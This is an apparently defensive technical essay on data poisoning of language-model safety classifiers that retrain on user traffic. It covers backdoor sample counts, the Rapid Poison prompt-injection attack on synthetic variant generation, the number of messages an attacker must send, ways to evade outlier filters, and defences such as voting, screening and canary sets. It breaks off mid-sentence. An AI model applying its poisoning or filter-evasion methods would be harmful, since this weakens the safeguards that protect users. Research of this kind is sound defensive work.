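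The figure of 3,000 attack points and the limit of ν/(1 − ν) therefore do not apply directly to a safety classifier built on a language model. Wang and Chaudhuri also left neural networks to future work. Their results are most relevant to a developer who freezes a language model and retrains only a final linear layer, because the representation of each message then stays fixed. Piet and colleagues used this setup in one of their tests.

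Forgetting probably has a similar, though less exact, effect in neural networks. A continual learner, which goes on training the same network on new data, can lose what it learned from older data. If the network is instead retrained from scratch on everything collected so far, the old examples can counteract the attacker's messages, as they do in the average, but how strongly depends on whether they resemble those messages. A million old requests about cooking may do little to hold the boundary in place for questions about network scanning, so an attacker with a tiny share of all traffic might still dominate the traffic on a narrow subject.

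The evidence that small steps can work on neural networks comes from other settings, such as Carlini's chain of blended pictures. Piet and colleagues tested weekly retraining, but without an attacker who adapted to the detector. Repeating their experiment with an attacker who studies each new version and sends jailbreaks that the detector only just misses would directly test whether small steps can also move a language-model classifier.

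## How many poisoned examples are needed and how synthetic data multiplies them

In a backdoor attack, the number of poisoned examples can matter much more than their share of the training data. The attacker chooses a feature that ordinary messages almost never contain, so training on ordinary messages does little to change what the classifier has learned about that feature. By contrast, an attacker who sends 5% of the traffic can barely move an average over all messages, because everyone else's messages outweigh theirs.

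If a training set has 250 poisoned messages that mention an invented product and carry the label "harmless", and 10,000 other messages that never mention it, the attacker wrote 2.4% of the messages but all of those about the product. Adding ten million messages about other things cuts the attacker's share to 0.0025%, but the classifier still has no other evidence about the product. The supplier's name in the SpamBayes example was similarly easy to poison because only ten legitimate emails contained it.

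### A near-constant number

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch to see how the number of poisoned examples needed changes with scale. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns. Larger models usually get more training text, so the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text to teach each model to write gibberish after a certain phrase.

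The backdoor worked in models of every size when their training text included 250 poisoned documents, but in none of them when it included only 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Results were similar when models of the two smaller sizes were trained on half or twice the usual amount of text.

Writing gibberish is a simple, low-stakes behaviour. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, cautioned that the pattern might not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as getting past safety guardrails. In one experiment closer to that, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well a given number of poisoned examples worked.

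The number depends on what the attacker wants the model to learn. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tried to make a small model leak users' credentials under certain conditions. No attempt with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up almost half of the data. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that a small, roughly constant number was also enough to poison a safety classifier when an insider could alter its training data.

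When Souly and colleagues continued training a poisoned model on clean text, the backdoor slowly became less reliable, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the training data. An attacker who poisons one version of a safety classifier might therefore have to add more poisoned examples in later rounds of retraining, unless the developer keeps the old ones in the training set.

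### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier of handwritten digits on 500 pictures that carried a small mark and a wrong label, along with correctly labelled pictures of other digits. When they put the mark on new pictures of those other digits, the classifier gave 9.8% of them the attacker's label. That share rose to 60.5% when the training data also included 9,000 correctly labelled, unmarked pictures of the digits they had poisoned.

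In the poisoned pictures, the mark always appears with certain digits, so either could explain the wrong label. The clean pictures show the same digits with their correct labels, which leaves the mark as the explanation. Adding 9,000 clean pictures of the other digits did not have this effect, and the rate fell slightly to 6.2%.

Clarke and colleagues describe the effect with a simple regression model. If P is the number of poisoned examples and C the number of clean ones, the strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, is

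strength = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + q·C))

Here q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same except for the trigger). The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. The table uses Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, with q = 1:

| Clean examples | Strength with 250 poisoned examples | Strength with 5,000 poisoned examples |
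|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 14% | 69% |
| 100,000 | 14% | 76% |

The backdoor has a strength of 12% when 20% of the examples are poisoned (250 of 1,250), but 76% when only 4.8% are poisoned (5,000 of 105,000). The poisoned share alone is therefore a poor guide to the danger. The number of poisoned examples limits how strong the backdoor can be, and similar clean data brings it closer to that limit.

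The last column resembles a result from one experiment with a language model. On their own, 5,000 poisoned examples had no effect, but when 100,000 similar clean examples were added, the hidden behaviour appeared in 72% of tests. The regression model does not explain another experiment, in which a large enough number of poisoned examples worked without any clean data.

Other studies have found that clean data weakens poison. Clarke and colleagues cite one in which attackers who poisoned less than about 5% of the human ratings used to train a chatbot could not create a backdoor that worked regardless of the request. The evidence is mixed, and none of Clarke and colleagues' experiments used a safety classifier. But a developer cannot assume that a large amount of ordinary traffic will neutralise a few hundred poisoned messages. Correctly labelled examples that contain the attacker's feature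 should work better, because they contradict the poison directly, but the developer would have to know what the feature is.

### How Rapid Response works

Attackers who write to a chatbot can add training examples only by sending messages that the developer will collect, and synthetic expansion can then turn each message into several examples. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed a retraining method built around this kind of expansion. They argued that developers should learn quickly from the jailbreaks that get through, rather than expect any fixed defence to block them all.

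The method starts when the developer notices a successful jailbreak. Peng and colleagues assume that a slower check, such as a human review, can recognise the harmful answer after the user has received it. A language model then summarises the jailbreak's strategy and writes new jailbreaks that use it to ask for other harmful things. In the main experiments, the model wrote 1,000 variants for each strategy.

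Next, the developer fine-tunes the input classifier on the original jailbreaks, the variants and an equal number of harmless requests. Finally, the developer resets the threshold so that the system refuses about as many requests as it did before. (With poisoned training data, this last step can let more harmful requests through, as explained at the start.)

Peng and colleagues tested the method with six jailbreak strategies and three chatbots, using Llama Guard 2 as the classifier. After training based on one example of each strategy, new attacks of the same kinds succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. Altered versions of the attacks, such as ones that hid a request in a different code, succeeded less than 1/15 as often.

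Much of this improvement came from the variants. After retraining without them, 12% of attacks in a combined test still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% after retraining with the full number of variants written by the language model. The researchers kept the training sets the same size by repeating the original jailbreaks when there were no variants, so the gain came from the variety of the examples, not from extra training.

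Anthropic got a similar benefit in the test described at the start, where attack success fell about twentyfold. It split about 16,000 prompts from human testers by date, trained on variants of the earlier half, and tested on the later half. Even without an attacker poisoning the data, false positives on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic says in its 2025 safeguards report that it "can use" this method, but doesn't say how often it does or how many variants it makes.

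The labels are the weak point, because the variants count as harmful only because they come from a harmful message, and nobody in Peng and colleagues' procedure checks them one by one. The language model sometimes fails to write a harmful variant. When told to write a jailbreak that would obtain bomb-making instructions, it once produced a request for help building an emergency alarm from household items. The size of the training sets suggests that Peng and colleagues kept such failures. A harmless text can therefore be labelled "harmful" by accident, and an attacker may be able to cause the same mistake on purpose. Peng and colleagues warned that attackers who knew about the method might find ways to exploit it.

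### How many messages an attacker has to send

Anthropic points out in its summary of Souly and colleagues' work that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any data into the training set, not producing enough of it. A short calculation shows how large that difficulty is for a retraining loop.

Let k be the number of poisoned examples the attacker needs. The developer samples a share s of the traffic for possible use in training, and each sampled message from the attacker has a probability p of passing the developer's screening. Each accepted message becomes m training examples. If the attacker sends M messages, the developer samples M × s of them on average and accepts M × s × p, which become M × s × p × m training examples. Setting this equal to k gives

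M = k / (s × p × m)

For k = 54, s = 1%, p = 50% and m = 3, the attacker has to send 3,600 messages. The developer samples 36 of them and accepts 18, and those 18 become 54 training examples. The next table changes one assumption at a time:

| Share sampled | Chance of passing | Examples per message | Messages needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 3 | 3,600 |
| 1% | 50% | 1 | 10,800 |
| 1% | 5% | 3 | 36,000 |
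| 0.1% | 50% | 3 | 36,000 |
| 100% | 50% | 3 | 36 |

On a service with a million requests a day, 3,600 messages are 0.36% of one day's traffic. An attacker would need far more, 5.5% of traffic every day, to shift Kloft and Laskov's detector of malicious web requests enough to let even the easiest exploit through.

The last row would apply if staff reviewed every item, as they might with reported jailbreaks. For example, Anthropic lets security researchers submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards for review. An attacker would need few submissions, but a careful reviewer could reduce the chance of passing to well below 50%.

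The formula gives an average, so fewer messages may get through than it predicts. If the developer samples and accepts messages independently, an attacker who sends 3,600 has only a slightly better than even chance of getting at least 18 through. For a 95% chance, the attacker would have to send about 5,100.

Luck matters most when each message produces many examples. With 1,000 variants per message, the formula gives 11 messages as enough, but there is only about a 5% chance that the developer accepts any of them. The attacker would need about 600 messages for a 95% chance that the developer accepts at least one, and that one message would supply far more than 54 examples.

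A multiplier of 1,000 is plausible. Peng and colleagues made 1,000 variants for each strategy regardless of how many examples they had seen, so the multiplier was 1,000 for a strategy with one known example and would be about 3.3 with 300. Synthetic expansion therefore gives each message the most influence when an attack is new and the developer has few other examples to learn from.

The calculation also depends on whether k stays constant. If the attacker needs 1% of the training data rather than a fixed number of examples, k grows with the training set. With 600,000 training examples, k would be 6,000, and the attacker would have to send 400,000 messages under the first row's assumptions.

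### Eighteen poisoned submissions

The 54 examples and the multiplier of three come from *Rapid Poison*, in which Huang and colleagues attacked a laboratory copy of Rapid Response. Their attacker is an outsider who can submit jailbreaks but cannot change the harmless examples or assign labels. Each submission must also be a plausible attack, or the developer would have no reason to learn from it.

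The classifier was Llama Guard 4, an open model with 12 billion parameters. Its training set contained 3,000 harmless requests and 3,000 variants that a language model had written from 900 jailbreaks. The attacker supplied 18 of the 900. Each jailbreak produced three or four variants, so the attacker's 18 became 54 to 72 of the 6,000 training examples, or about 1%. Somewhat fewer were actually poisoned, because the attack did not work on every variant.

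As mentioned earlier, the poisoned classifier came to treat chosen formats, subjects and company names as signs of harm. The table shows how many harmless requests of each targeted kind it flagged:

| Harmless requests targeted | Share flagged after poisoning |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 100% |
| Questions in JSON, a data format | 100% |
| Professional law | 98% |
| Econometrics | 96% |
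| International law | 75% |
| Machine learning | 73% |
| High-school biology | 47% |

Without poisoning, the classifier flagged close to zero questions. When the attacker targeted one of the five subjects, it flagged an average of 78% of questions on that subject and 5% of questions on others. The damage sometimes spread to related subjects, especially when the target was econometrics. An attack on professional law would be close to a complete outage for a law firm that used the chatbot, while most other customers would notice nothing.

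The results for ordinary requests of all kinds are harder to interpret. In their introduction, Huang and colleagues report a false positive rate of up to 88% with 1% of the training data poisoned, but one of their charts shows 39% to 50% with 5% poisoned. Either rate would make the classifier unusable, but the difference matters for estimating how much poisoned data an attacker needs. Huang and colleagues also found that a similar share of poisoned data could make the classifier miss many harmful requests.

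These attacks relied on prompt injection against the language model that writes the variants. Without prompt injection, Huang and colleagues got the classifier to flag only 6% to 9.5% of harmless requests that mentioned particular chatbots, compared with over 90% in their strongest tests. The main danger in this pipeline is therefore that an attacker can take control of the variant-writing model. Ordinary variants of an oddly worded jailbreak do much less damage.

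Huang and colleagues assume that the developer accepts the poisoned submissions. They offer some support for this: another language model judged 97% of the submissions harmful, compared with 90% of ordinary jailbreaks. About 88% of the submissions still pursued the original harmful goal, almost the same as for ordinary jailbreaks. A developer who checked only these two things would probably accept most of them. If p were 88% instead of 50%, the attacker in the first row of the table would need about 2,000 messages instead of 3,600. But a real developer might also discard near-duplicates, ignore new accounts or have a person read each submission.

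The experiment also does not show that 54 poisoned examples would be enough elsewhere. Huang and colleagues varied the poisoned share, but always relative to 6,000 training examples. They did not fix the number of poisoned examples and enlarge the rest of the set, as Souly and colleagues did. They also did not follow the classifier through later updates, in which clean data might have weakened the effect or, as in Clarke and colleagues' experiments, strengthened it.

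Huang and colleagues write in a closing statement that a single crafted input expands into "hundreds" of poisoned training examples, although in their own experiment it expanded into three or four. Hundreds would be possible in Peng and colleagues' setting, where one jailbreak could lead to 1,000 variants, but nobody has tested the attack there.

### Do speed, generalization and resistance conflict?

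Huang and colleagues argue more broadly that a rapid response system cannot simultaneously adapt quickly to new threats, generalize well and resist manipulation of its training data. By generalizing well, they mean that the classifier still recognises harmless requests, including ones unlike those it trained on. If they are right, a developer who wants a safer retraining loop has to accept slower updates or more false alarms.

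The paper's experiments show that one fast pipeline was easy to poison. To show that the three goals conflict, the researchers would have had to change one and measure the others, for example by comparing a fast version of the pipeline with a slower one. They did not do this, nor did they prove mathematically that the goals are incompatible.

One of Huang and colleagues' own results also counts against the claim. When they replaced the variant-writing model with one trained to resist prompt injection, the false positive rate on professional law fell from 98% to 0%, with no obvious need for a slower process. They reply that their attack was fixed and handwritten, and that other researchers have since broken the more resistant model. That is a good reason not to rely on this defence alone, but it does not show that every fast and accurate system must be easy to poison. However, the test covered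 only one subject, and they do not report how well the classifier in this setup learned to block new jailbreaks.

There is more time for checks than the claim suggests. Anthropic can create and evaluate a new classifier within a few hours, but according to its safeguards report, adjusting its classifiers to fix a vulnerability often takes one to ten days in total. A language model could check a few thousand variants in that time. Sangfor's system already uses an AI agent to check that each generated example fits its label, although Ming and colleagues did not test this check against an attacker.

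The evidence is better for a narrower trade-off. Writing more variants helped Peng and colleagues' classifier block new attacks, but it also multiplies any poison that gets through. Without variants, the attacker in the example would have to send 10,800 messages instead of 3,600, but the classifier would lose most of the protection that variants provide. Checking the variants might preserve much more of that protection. If a check removed 90% of the poisoned variants and few of the others, the attacker would need 36,000 messages, and the classifier could still learn from nearly all the genuine variants.

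## Limiting what traffic may enter the training set

Developers can check the variants only after a language model has generated them from the poisoned examples. They can also act earlier by restricting who contributes training examples, which examples they accept and how much influence each one has.

### Limits on each source

Bursztein recommends limiting each user's share of the training data. A developer can cap the number of examples from each user or give each successive report from a user less weight. For instance, if an account's first report has a weight of 1, its second 1/2, its third 1/3 and so on, 1,000 reports from that account have a total weight of about 7.5. The same limits can apply to IP addresses.

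Both limits work well against someone who sends thousands of reports from a few accounts, but they do little against an attack that needs few submissions. The attack in *Rapid Poison* took 18, so with a cap of one per account the attacker needs 18 accounts, and every submission keeps its full weight. If the developer samples messages at random, the attacker needs a few more accounts under the same cap. In the earlier calculation, the developer sampled 1% of messages and accepted half of those, so an account that sends 200 messages has a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted. On average, 29 such accounts would get 18 messages into the training set. Accounts are also easy to buy. Bursztein writes that limits on how often an account or IP address can act are a major reason for the active black markets in both.

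Giving more weight to reporters with a good record, as Cloudmark does, makes newly bought accounts less useful to an attacker. But the attacker can build up a record by correctly reporting obvious spam for a while, or hijack accounts that already have one. This would take a lot of work for 3,000 accounts but very little for 18. Reputation also depends on other people reporting the same things. If the attacker's false reports are about a subject few other users mention, there may be nobody to disagree with them.

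### Decoys and trusted contributors

A spam trap is an unused email address hidden on a web page where address-harvesting software will find it but people won't see it. Legitimate senders have no reason to write to it, so a filter can treat everything sent there as spam without human labels. An AI company could try something similar with a decoy access key that appears to have been leaked, though people who use a stolen key may still ask ordinary questions.

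Anyone who discovers a spam trap can send it messages full of ordinary business words, which the filter then learns as signs of spam. *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Miller, Hu and colleagues, 2018) points out that known spam sources can do the same without finding a trap, because filters automatically label their mail as spam.

Chung and Mok used this idea against Autograph, a system that writes rules for blocking computer worms by studying traffic from suspicious machines. As Nelson and colleagues describe it, the attacking machine first misbehaves so that Autograph marks it as suspicious. It then sends traffic that resembles legitimate requests, which leads Autograph to write rules that block real users. A decoy that labels everything as harmful may also expose the developer to missed attacks as well as false alarms. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang and colleagues also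 made a classifier miss harmful requests while controlling only examples labelled harmful.

A developer can wait until similar messages reach several unrelated decoys before learning from them. This helps if the attacker has found only one.

Data from paid testers and vetted user reports is harder to abuse, because the developer knows who sent it and someone reads it. But there is little of it, and it covers only the attacks that testers think of or users notice. Even careful reviewers can miss poisoned examples. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images that had correct labels and only slight changes. Text may be easier to inspect because a reviewer can read every word, but the reviewer has little reason to object to a correctly labelled spam email that contains a competitor's name.

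A few poisoned examples in a trusted collection can badly weaken a filter that uses the collection as its standard of clean data. In the same study, five defences of this kind failed once less than 1% of the trusted examples were poisoned. For one of them, a single poisoned image among 100 made it perform worse than guessing.

### Measuring the effect of each message

Nelson and colleagues proposed Reject On Negative Impact, a method that trains the filter on a small set of messages, trains it again with one new message added, and compares the errors of the two versions on a separate validation set. If the new message causes many extra errors, the method excludes it from the training data.

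Their 2008 test averaged results over five pairs of sets, each with 20 training messages and 50 validation messages, about half of them legitimate. Small training sets make the effect easier to see, since one message among 21 can change a filter much more than one among 10,000. The researchers tested 120 ordinary spam emails and ran each of seven versions of the dictionary attack 15 times. Adding a dictionary email made the filter recognise at least 6.8 fewer legitimate emails on average. For ordinary spam, the average loss was at most 4.4. A threshold between these two figures therefore caught every attack email and rejected none of the ordinary spam.

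The method could not tell focused attack emails from ordinary spam, because a focused attack targets an email that has not arrived yet. In the earlier example, the small supplier's name appeared in 10 of 5,000 legitimate emails. A validation set with 25 legitimate emails has only about a 5% chance of including one of those ten. Even if one of the five validation sets includes one and the attack makes the filter misjudge it, the average loss is only 0.2 emails, compared with the 4.4 that ordinary spam can cause. A backdoor in a safety classifier would go undetected for the same reason unless the validation set happened to contain its trigger.

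Miller and colleagues add that the method needs a held-out set of labelled examples and an initially clean classifier. If the original training data is already poisoned, the developer would have to compare an enormous number of possible clean subsets. In a retraining loop, each poisoned message that gets through makes this problem worse, because later rounds may judge new messages partly against it.

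One defense is to model spam as two groups and discard the group whose emails look mostly legitimate. In a test with about 16,000 genuine training emails, a filter using this defense stayed around 90% accurate with as many as 100,000 attack emails, while an ordinary filter's accuracy fell quickly beyond 20,000. The test is good evidence that the defense works against large numbers of poisoned emails, but little evidence that it works against a few dozen.

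The computation required is another obstacle. Retraining a filter that counts words takes very little time, but testing 6,000 new examples five times each on a language-model classifier would take at least 30,000 training runs. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) instead filters examples by their influence on a text-summarisation model. It reports that this method found 90.4% of the poisoned examples when they made up 10% of the data, and 73.8% when the attacker spread them evenly between high and low influence.

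### Removing outliers

An outlier filter removes training examples that look unlike the rest of their class. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) studied a combination of two such filters for linear classifiers. One removes examples too far from the centre of their class. The other does the same but measures distance only along the line through the centres of the two classes.

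The researchers calculated an approximate upper limit on the damage that any attack could do. The limit assumes that there is enough data for errors in training to resemble errors in use, and that unusual clean examples have little effect on the classifier. They also built attacks to see how much damage was possible in practice:

| Data | Poison added, as a share of the clean data | Class centres used by the filter | Error without an attack | Error after the attack |
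|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 30% | True | 1% | At most 4% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 30% | Estimated from poisoned data | 1% | 40% |
| Pictures of dogs and fish | 30% | True | 1% | At most 4% |
| Pictures of dogs and fish | 30% | Estimated from poisoned data | 1% | 22% |
| IMDB reviews | 3% | True | 12% | 23% |

With the true centres, the guaranteed limits for the two image datasets were 7% and 10%. But a working filter has to estimate the centres from the data it is cleaning, so poisoned examples can move the centres and make the filter accept examples it would otherwise have removed. The image datasets remained safe when the poison was 5% or less.

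The reviews were vulnerable even when the filter used the true centres. They contain almost 90,000 different words, most of them unrelated to whether a review is positive, so an attacker can change a text in many ways without moving it far from the centre. Calculating the limits requires clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues intend them for comparing designs rather than for guaranteeing a working system.

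A year later, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks that got past five kinds of outlier filter. Each filter removed the most suspicious 5% of each class, and the attacker added 3% poison. The attacks raised the error rate from 3% to 24% on a collection of Enron spam and legitimate email, and from 12% to 29% on the reviews.

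The method included placing poisoned examples close together. A filter that removes examples far from their fifth-nearest neighbour will keep a tight group of six, however far the group is from everything else. Koh and colleagues proved that an attacker needs only two distinct examples, one for each class, repeated many times, against two common kinds of linear classifier with a fixed filter of a suitable shape. Adding a little random noise to the copies makes a check for duplicates miss them.

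The attacker in that study knew the clean training data, the training method and the test examples, which is more than an outsider would normally know about a safety classifier. Older attacks, which were not designed to evade filters, all failed against the same defences, so outlier filters are worth having against attackers who do not plan for them.

Filters that remove poisoned examples as outliers work poorly with rapid retraining. The first examples of a new jailbreak are outliers too, so a strict filter would remove the messages the developer most needs. A looser filter that accepts tight groups of similar messages would accept the variants that synthetic expansion generates from a submission, whether that submission was genuine or poisoned.

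Newer filters have had good results with pictures and sound. Han and colleagues compare the training data with a small set of examples that experts have confirmed as clean or poisoned, so the developer has to find a few poisoned examples first. In tests on small colour photographs, against attacks without a trigger, their method found at least 480 of 500 poisoned pictures and discarded less than 2% of the training data. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for pairs of images and text that suppressed a wide range of attacks, but reports that attackers who adapt and false alarms on clean collections remain problems.

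A filter that removes nearly all the poison may still leave enough for the attack to succeed. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026) describes a filter for recordings of spoken commands that removed over 98% of the poison in most tests. But in one test, removing 99% left 54 poisoned recordings, and a few dozen were enough to make the attack's success rate jump.

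Text written to look ordinary is harder to filter. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 harmless ones, all of them plausible mathematics exercises. The researchers tried several outlier detectors and a language model that judged the quality of each example, and most of the setups found none of the poisoned examples.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) got poisoned data past a language model that had been told exactly how the attack worked. They told another model to love the United Kingdom and to give short answers to everyday questions, then removed every answer that hinted at the country. Models trained on the remaining answers still became more favourable towards the United Kingdom. None of the 11 defences tested, including rewording every answer, reliably stopped the attack.

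This attack needs far more control than an ordinary user has. In most of the experiments, all of the training data were poisoned. Success depended on the poisoned share, and 2,000 poisoned examples in 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in 10,000. The attack also changed a chatbot's preferences, not a classifier's decisions. For a retraining loop, the result matters most if someone has tampered with the model that writes the synthetic examples. Draganov and colleagues recommend checking where data came from and auditing models after training, in addition to filtering.

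### Separate classifiers that vote

A developer who cannot find the poison can limit how far it spreads. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate parts, trains one classifier on each part and lets the classifiers vote. A hash, which is a fixed calculation on each example, determines the example's part, so adding or removing one example can change only one classifier's vote.

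Suppose 51 classifiers vote on a request, and 38 call it harmful while 13 call it harmless. If an attacker alters 12 of the parts and all the classifiers trained on them switch from harmful to harmless, the request is still judged harmful, 26 to 25. Altering a thirteenth part could reverse the decision. With two possible answers and an odd number of classifiers, the number of altered parts a decision can withstand is half the difference between the votes, rounded down. This number can never exceed half the number of classifiers, so the most any decision could withstand here is 25.

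This guarantee holds whatever content the attacker chooses, even if nobody can recognise it as poison. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that it also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool the classifiers if they were trained on clean data.

Accuracy suffers because each classifier learns from only a small part of the data. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for handwritten digits and for the same kind of colour photographs that Han and colleagues used:

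| Data | Classifiers | Accuracy of the vote | Changes that at least half of the test pictures can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 44.52% | None |

A change here means adding or removing one picture. Photographs, unlike digits, are not easy to learn from a few dozen examples, so dividing them further reduced both accuracy and protection. The loss was much smaller when every classifier could also learn from all the pictures with the labels removed. With 1,000 classifiers, this version reached 89.02% accuracy on photographs, and its predictions for at least half of the test pictures could withstand 392 false labels. It protects only against false labels and assumes that the attacker has not tampered with the pictures.

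*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that partitioned voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection if the classifiers learn as efficiently as possible from their data. The argument depends on an unproven conjecture. If the conjecture is right, most of the method's drawbacks would remain under any other design that protected as well.

Synthetic expansion complicates the guarantee, because the hash would assign variants of the same submission to different parts. If the 54 poisoned examples in *Rapid Poison* were assigned at random among 51 parts, they would reach about 33 of them. One submission with 1,000 variants would reach all 51. The developer therefore has to assign each submission to a part before expanding it, and keep its variants there. The attacker's 18 submissions would then reach about 15 parts, which is still more than the 12 that a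 vote of 38 to 13 is certain to withstand. Assigning whole accounts to parts would also stop a single account from affecting several votes.

Voting may work better in practice than the guarantee suggests, since a classifier can train on poisoned examples without learning from them. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested an attack that altered 10% of the preference data used to train a small language model. With three targets, the attack succeeded 9%, 24% and 36% of the time against a single model, and less than 2% of the time against a vote of 20 models. If the researchers divided the data at random, each model's training data was still about 10% poisoned but contained only a twentieth of the poisoned examples. The improvement would then fit Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share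 of the data.

Voting also limits how much a safety classifier can learn from genuine reports, and this is the larger problem. If 38 of the 51 classifiers label a new jailbreak harmless, at least 13 of them have to change their label before the system blocks it. One genuine submission can change only one classifier, because all its variants go into the same part of the data. A developer who divides the data this way loses much of the ability to respond quickly to a single report.

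### Dividing the data by time

*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) divides the training data by when it arrived. Its guarantee depends only on how long ago the attack began or how long it lasted, regardless of how many poisoned examples the attacker sends. The developer trains one classifier on each month's data and takes a majority vote of the latest 24. If an attack began eight months ago, the 16 older classifiers are clean. If 13 of those 16 classify a request as harmful, it will be blocked even if all eight newer ones classify it as harmless, because the vote is then 13 to 11.

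Wang and Feizi tested this by sorting news headlines from 2012 to 2017 into 41 categories. For a sizable share of the headlines, the decision was provably safe from attacks that had begun up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that had lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Accuracy was only slightly below the 54% of a single classifier trained on the latest month. Training also takes little compute, because the developer trains only one new classifier per update and keeps the old ones.

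The guarantee assumes that attackers cannot falsify arrival times, which is reasonable for a provider that records them itself. Letting fake accounts age before use would not help attackers, because the guarantee depends on when the messages arrive. But the vote is slow to block new attacks. If only classifiers trained after a jailbreak appeared can recognise it, a vote of 24 monthly classifiers would take 13 months to block it. With weekly classifiers it would take 13 weeks, but the protection against old attacks would also shrink to weeks.

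### Screening submissions before expansion

Huang and colleagues tested two defences against the prompt injection in *Rapid Poison*. In the first, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, checked each submission for hidden instructions before expansion began. It missed 10.3% of the poisoned submissions and wrongly rejected 3.8% of the clean ones. Poison designed to block programming requests got through most often, at 24.1%, followed by poison aimed at multiple-choice questions, at 18.5%.

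At the average pass rate, an attacker would have to send about 175 submissions to get 18 past the screen, and at the highest rate about 75. With the screen in place, the developer would lose about 34 of every 900 genuine jailbreaks. That loss is worth accepting when each submission produces three variants. The case for the screen is weaker when each produces 1,000, because one success may then be enough. If the screen catches submissions independently, an attacker who sends 18 has an 86% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the average pass rate.

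Genuine jailbreaks are hard to separate from poisoned ones because both try to manipulate a language model. Removing the hidden instructions and keeping the rest worked poorly. It deleted everything in 35% of the poisoned submissions that the screen caught and left traces of the attacker's template in 56%.

The second defence was to write the variants with Meta SecAlign, the hardened 70-billion-parameter version of Llama described earlier, which stopped the attack on professional law questions. Huang and colleagues expect a specialised model to write worse variants than the most capable general models, so a developer who uses one may get weaker protection against new jailbreaks.

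Their caution about fixed, handwritten attacks also applies to the screening test, so developers should expect a miss rate of at least 10.3% against attackers who adapt. Other researchers have found ways past several detectors. If the screening model or the generator is publicly available, an attacker can also test wordings on it in private and submit only those that work.

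## Testing each update against fixed examples and a fixed older classifier

Screening misses some poisoned submissions, so developers also need to check the classifier that training produces. They can test every new version on a canary set, a collection of correctly labeled examples that are never used in training. If a new version misclassifies too many of these examples, the developers don't deploy it.

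Bursztein's article, based on experience defending Google's services, recommends requiring a classifier to predict accurately on a "golden dataset" of selected attacks and normal content before launch. It also recommends comparing the new classifier with the previous one, on live traffic or stored data. It doesn't specify the dataset's size or a pass mark.

### What goes into a canary set

The fixed test set needs known attacks, to check that a new version still detects them, and ordinary requests, to check that it hasn't started to block normal use. It also needs harmless requests about sensitive subjects, such as how a vaccine weakens a virus or how a detective might recognise arsenic poisoning, because a small shift in the classifier will probably affect these first.

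*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a similar test for language models in general, using a small frozen set of core tasks and past failures that runs automatically whenever the model or its prompts change. For a safety classifier, the past failures would include every jailbreak that once got through.

People, rather than a language model, should label the examples. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) had a language model label two public collections of safety examples, and it agreed with the human labels 92% and 93% of the time. At that rate, a model would disagree with people on more than 20 examples in a canary set of 300, so its labels are too unreliable for a test meant to detect a loss of one percentage point.

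Few people should see the examples, because an attacker who knows them can design poisoned data that doesn't change the classifier's results on them. The staff who train the classifier should see scores for each subject but not the examples, or they may tune the training to those examples.

There is some evidence that keeping test data hidden stops developers from fitting their systems to it. In TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, teams submitted detectors that evaluators ran on hidden data. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, checked several teams' entries in one round. The detectors often did better on the published training data than on the hidden test data. But they did not do noticeably better on the test data than on a second hidden set, so the teams had apparently not tuned them to the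 test data through repeated submissions.

The release software should block any version that fails, unless a named person decides to override it. In Sandoval and Topcu's experiments, an update passed only if its detection rate was at most five percentage points below the earlier standard and its false positive rate was at most five points above. When they retrained a classifier five times on the same new data, its detection rate rose by 6.3 points on average, but four of the five versions exceeded the false positive limit. Checking only detection would have missed this problem.

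### What a test of a given size can detect

Suppose a new version gets all n canaries right. If its true failure rate on similar inputs is f, the chance of this happening is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible:

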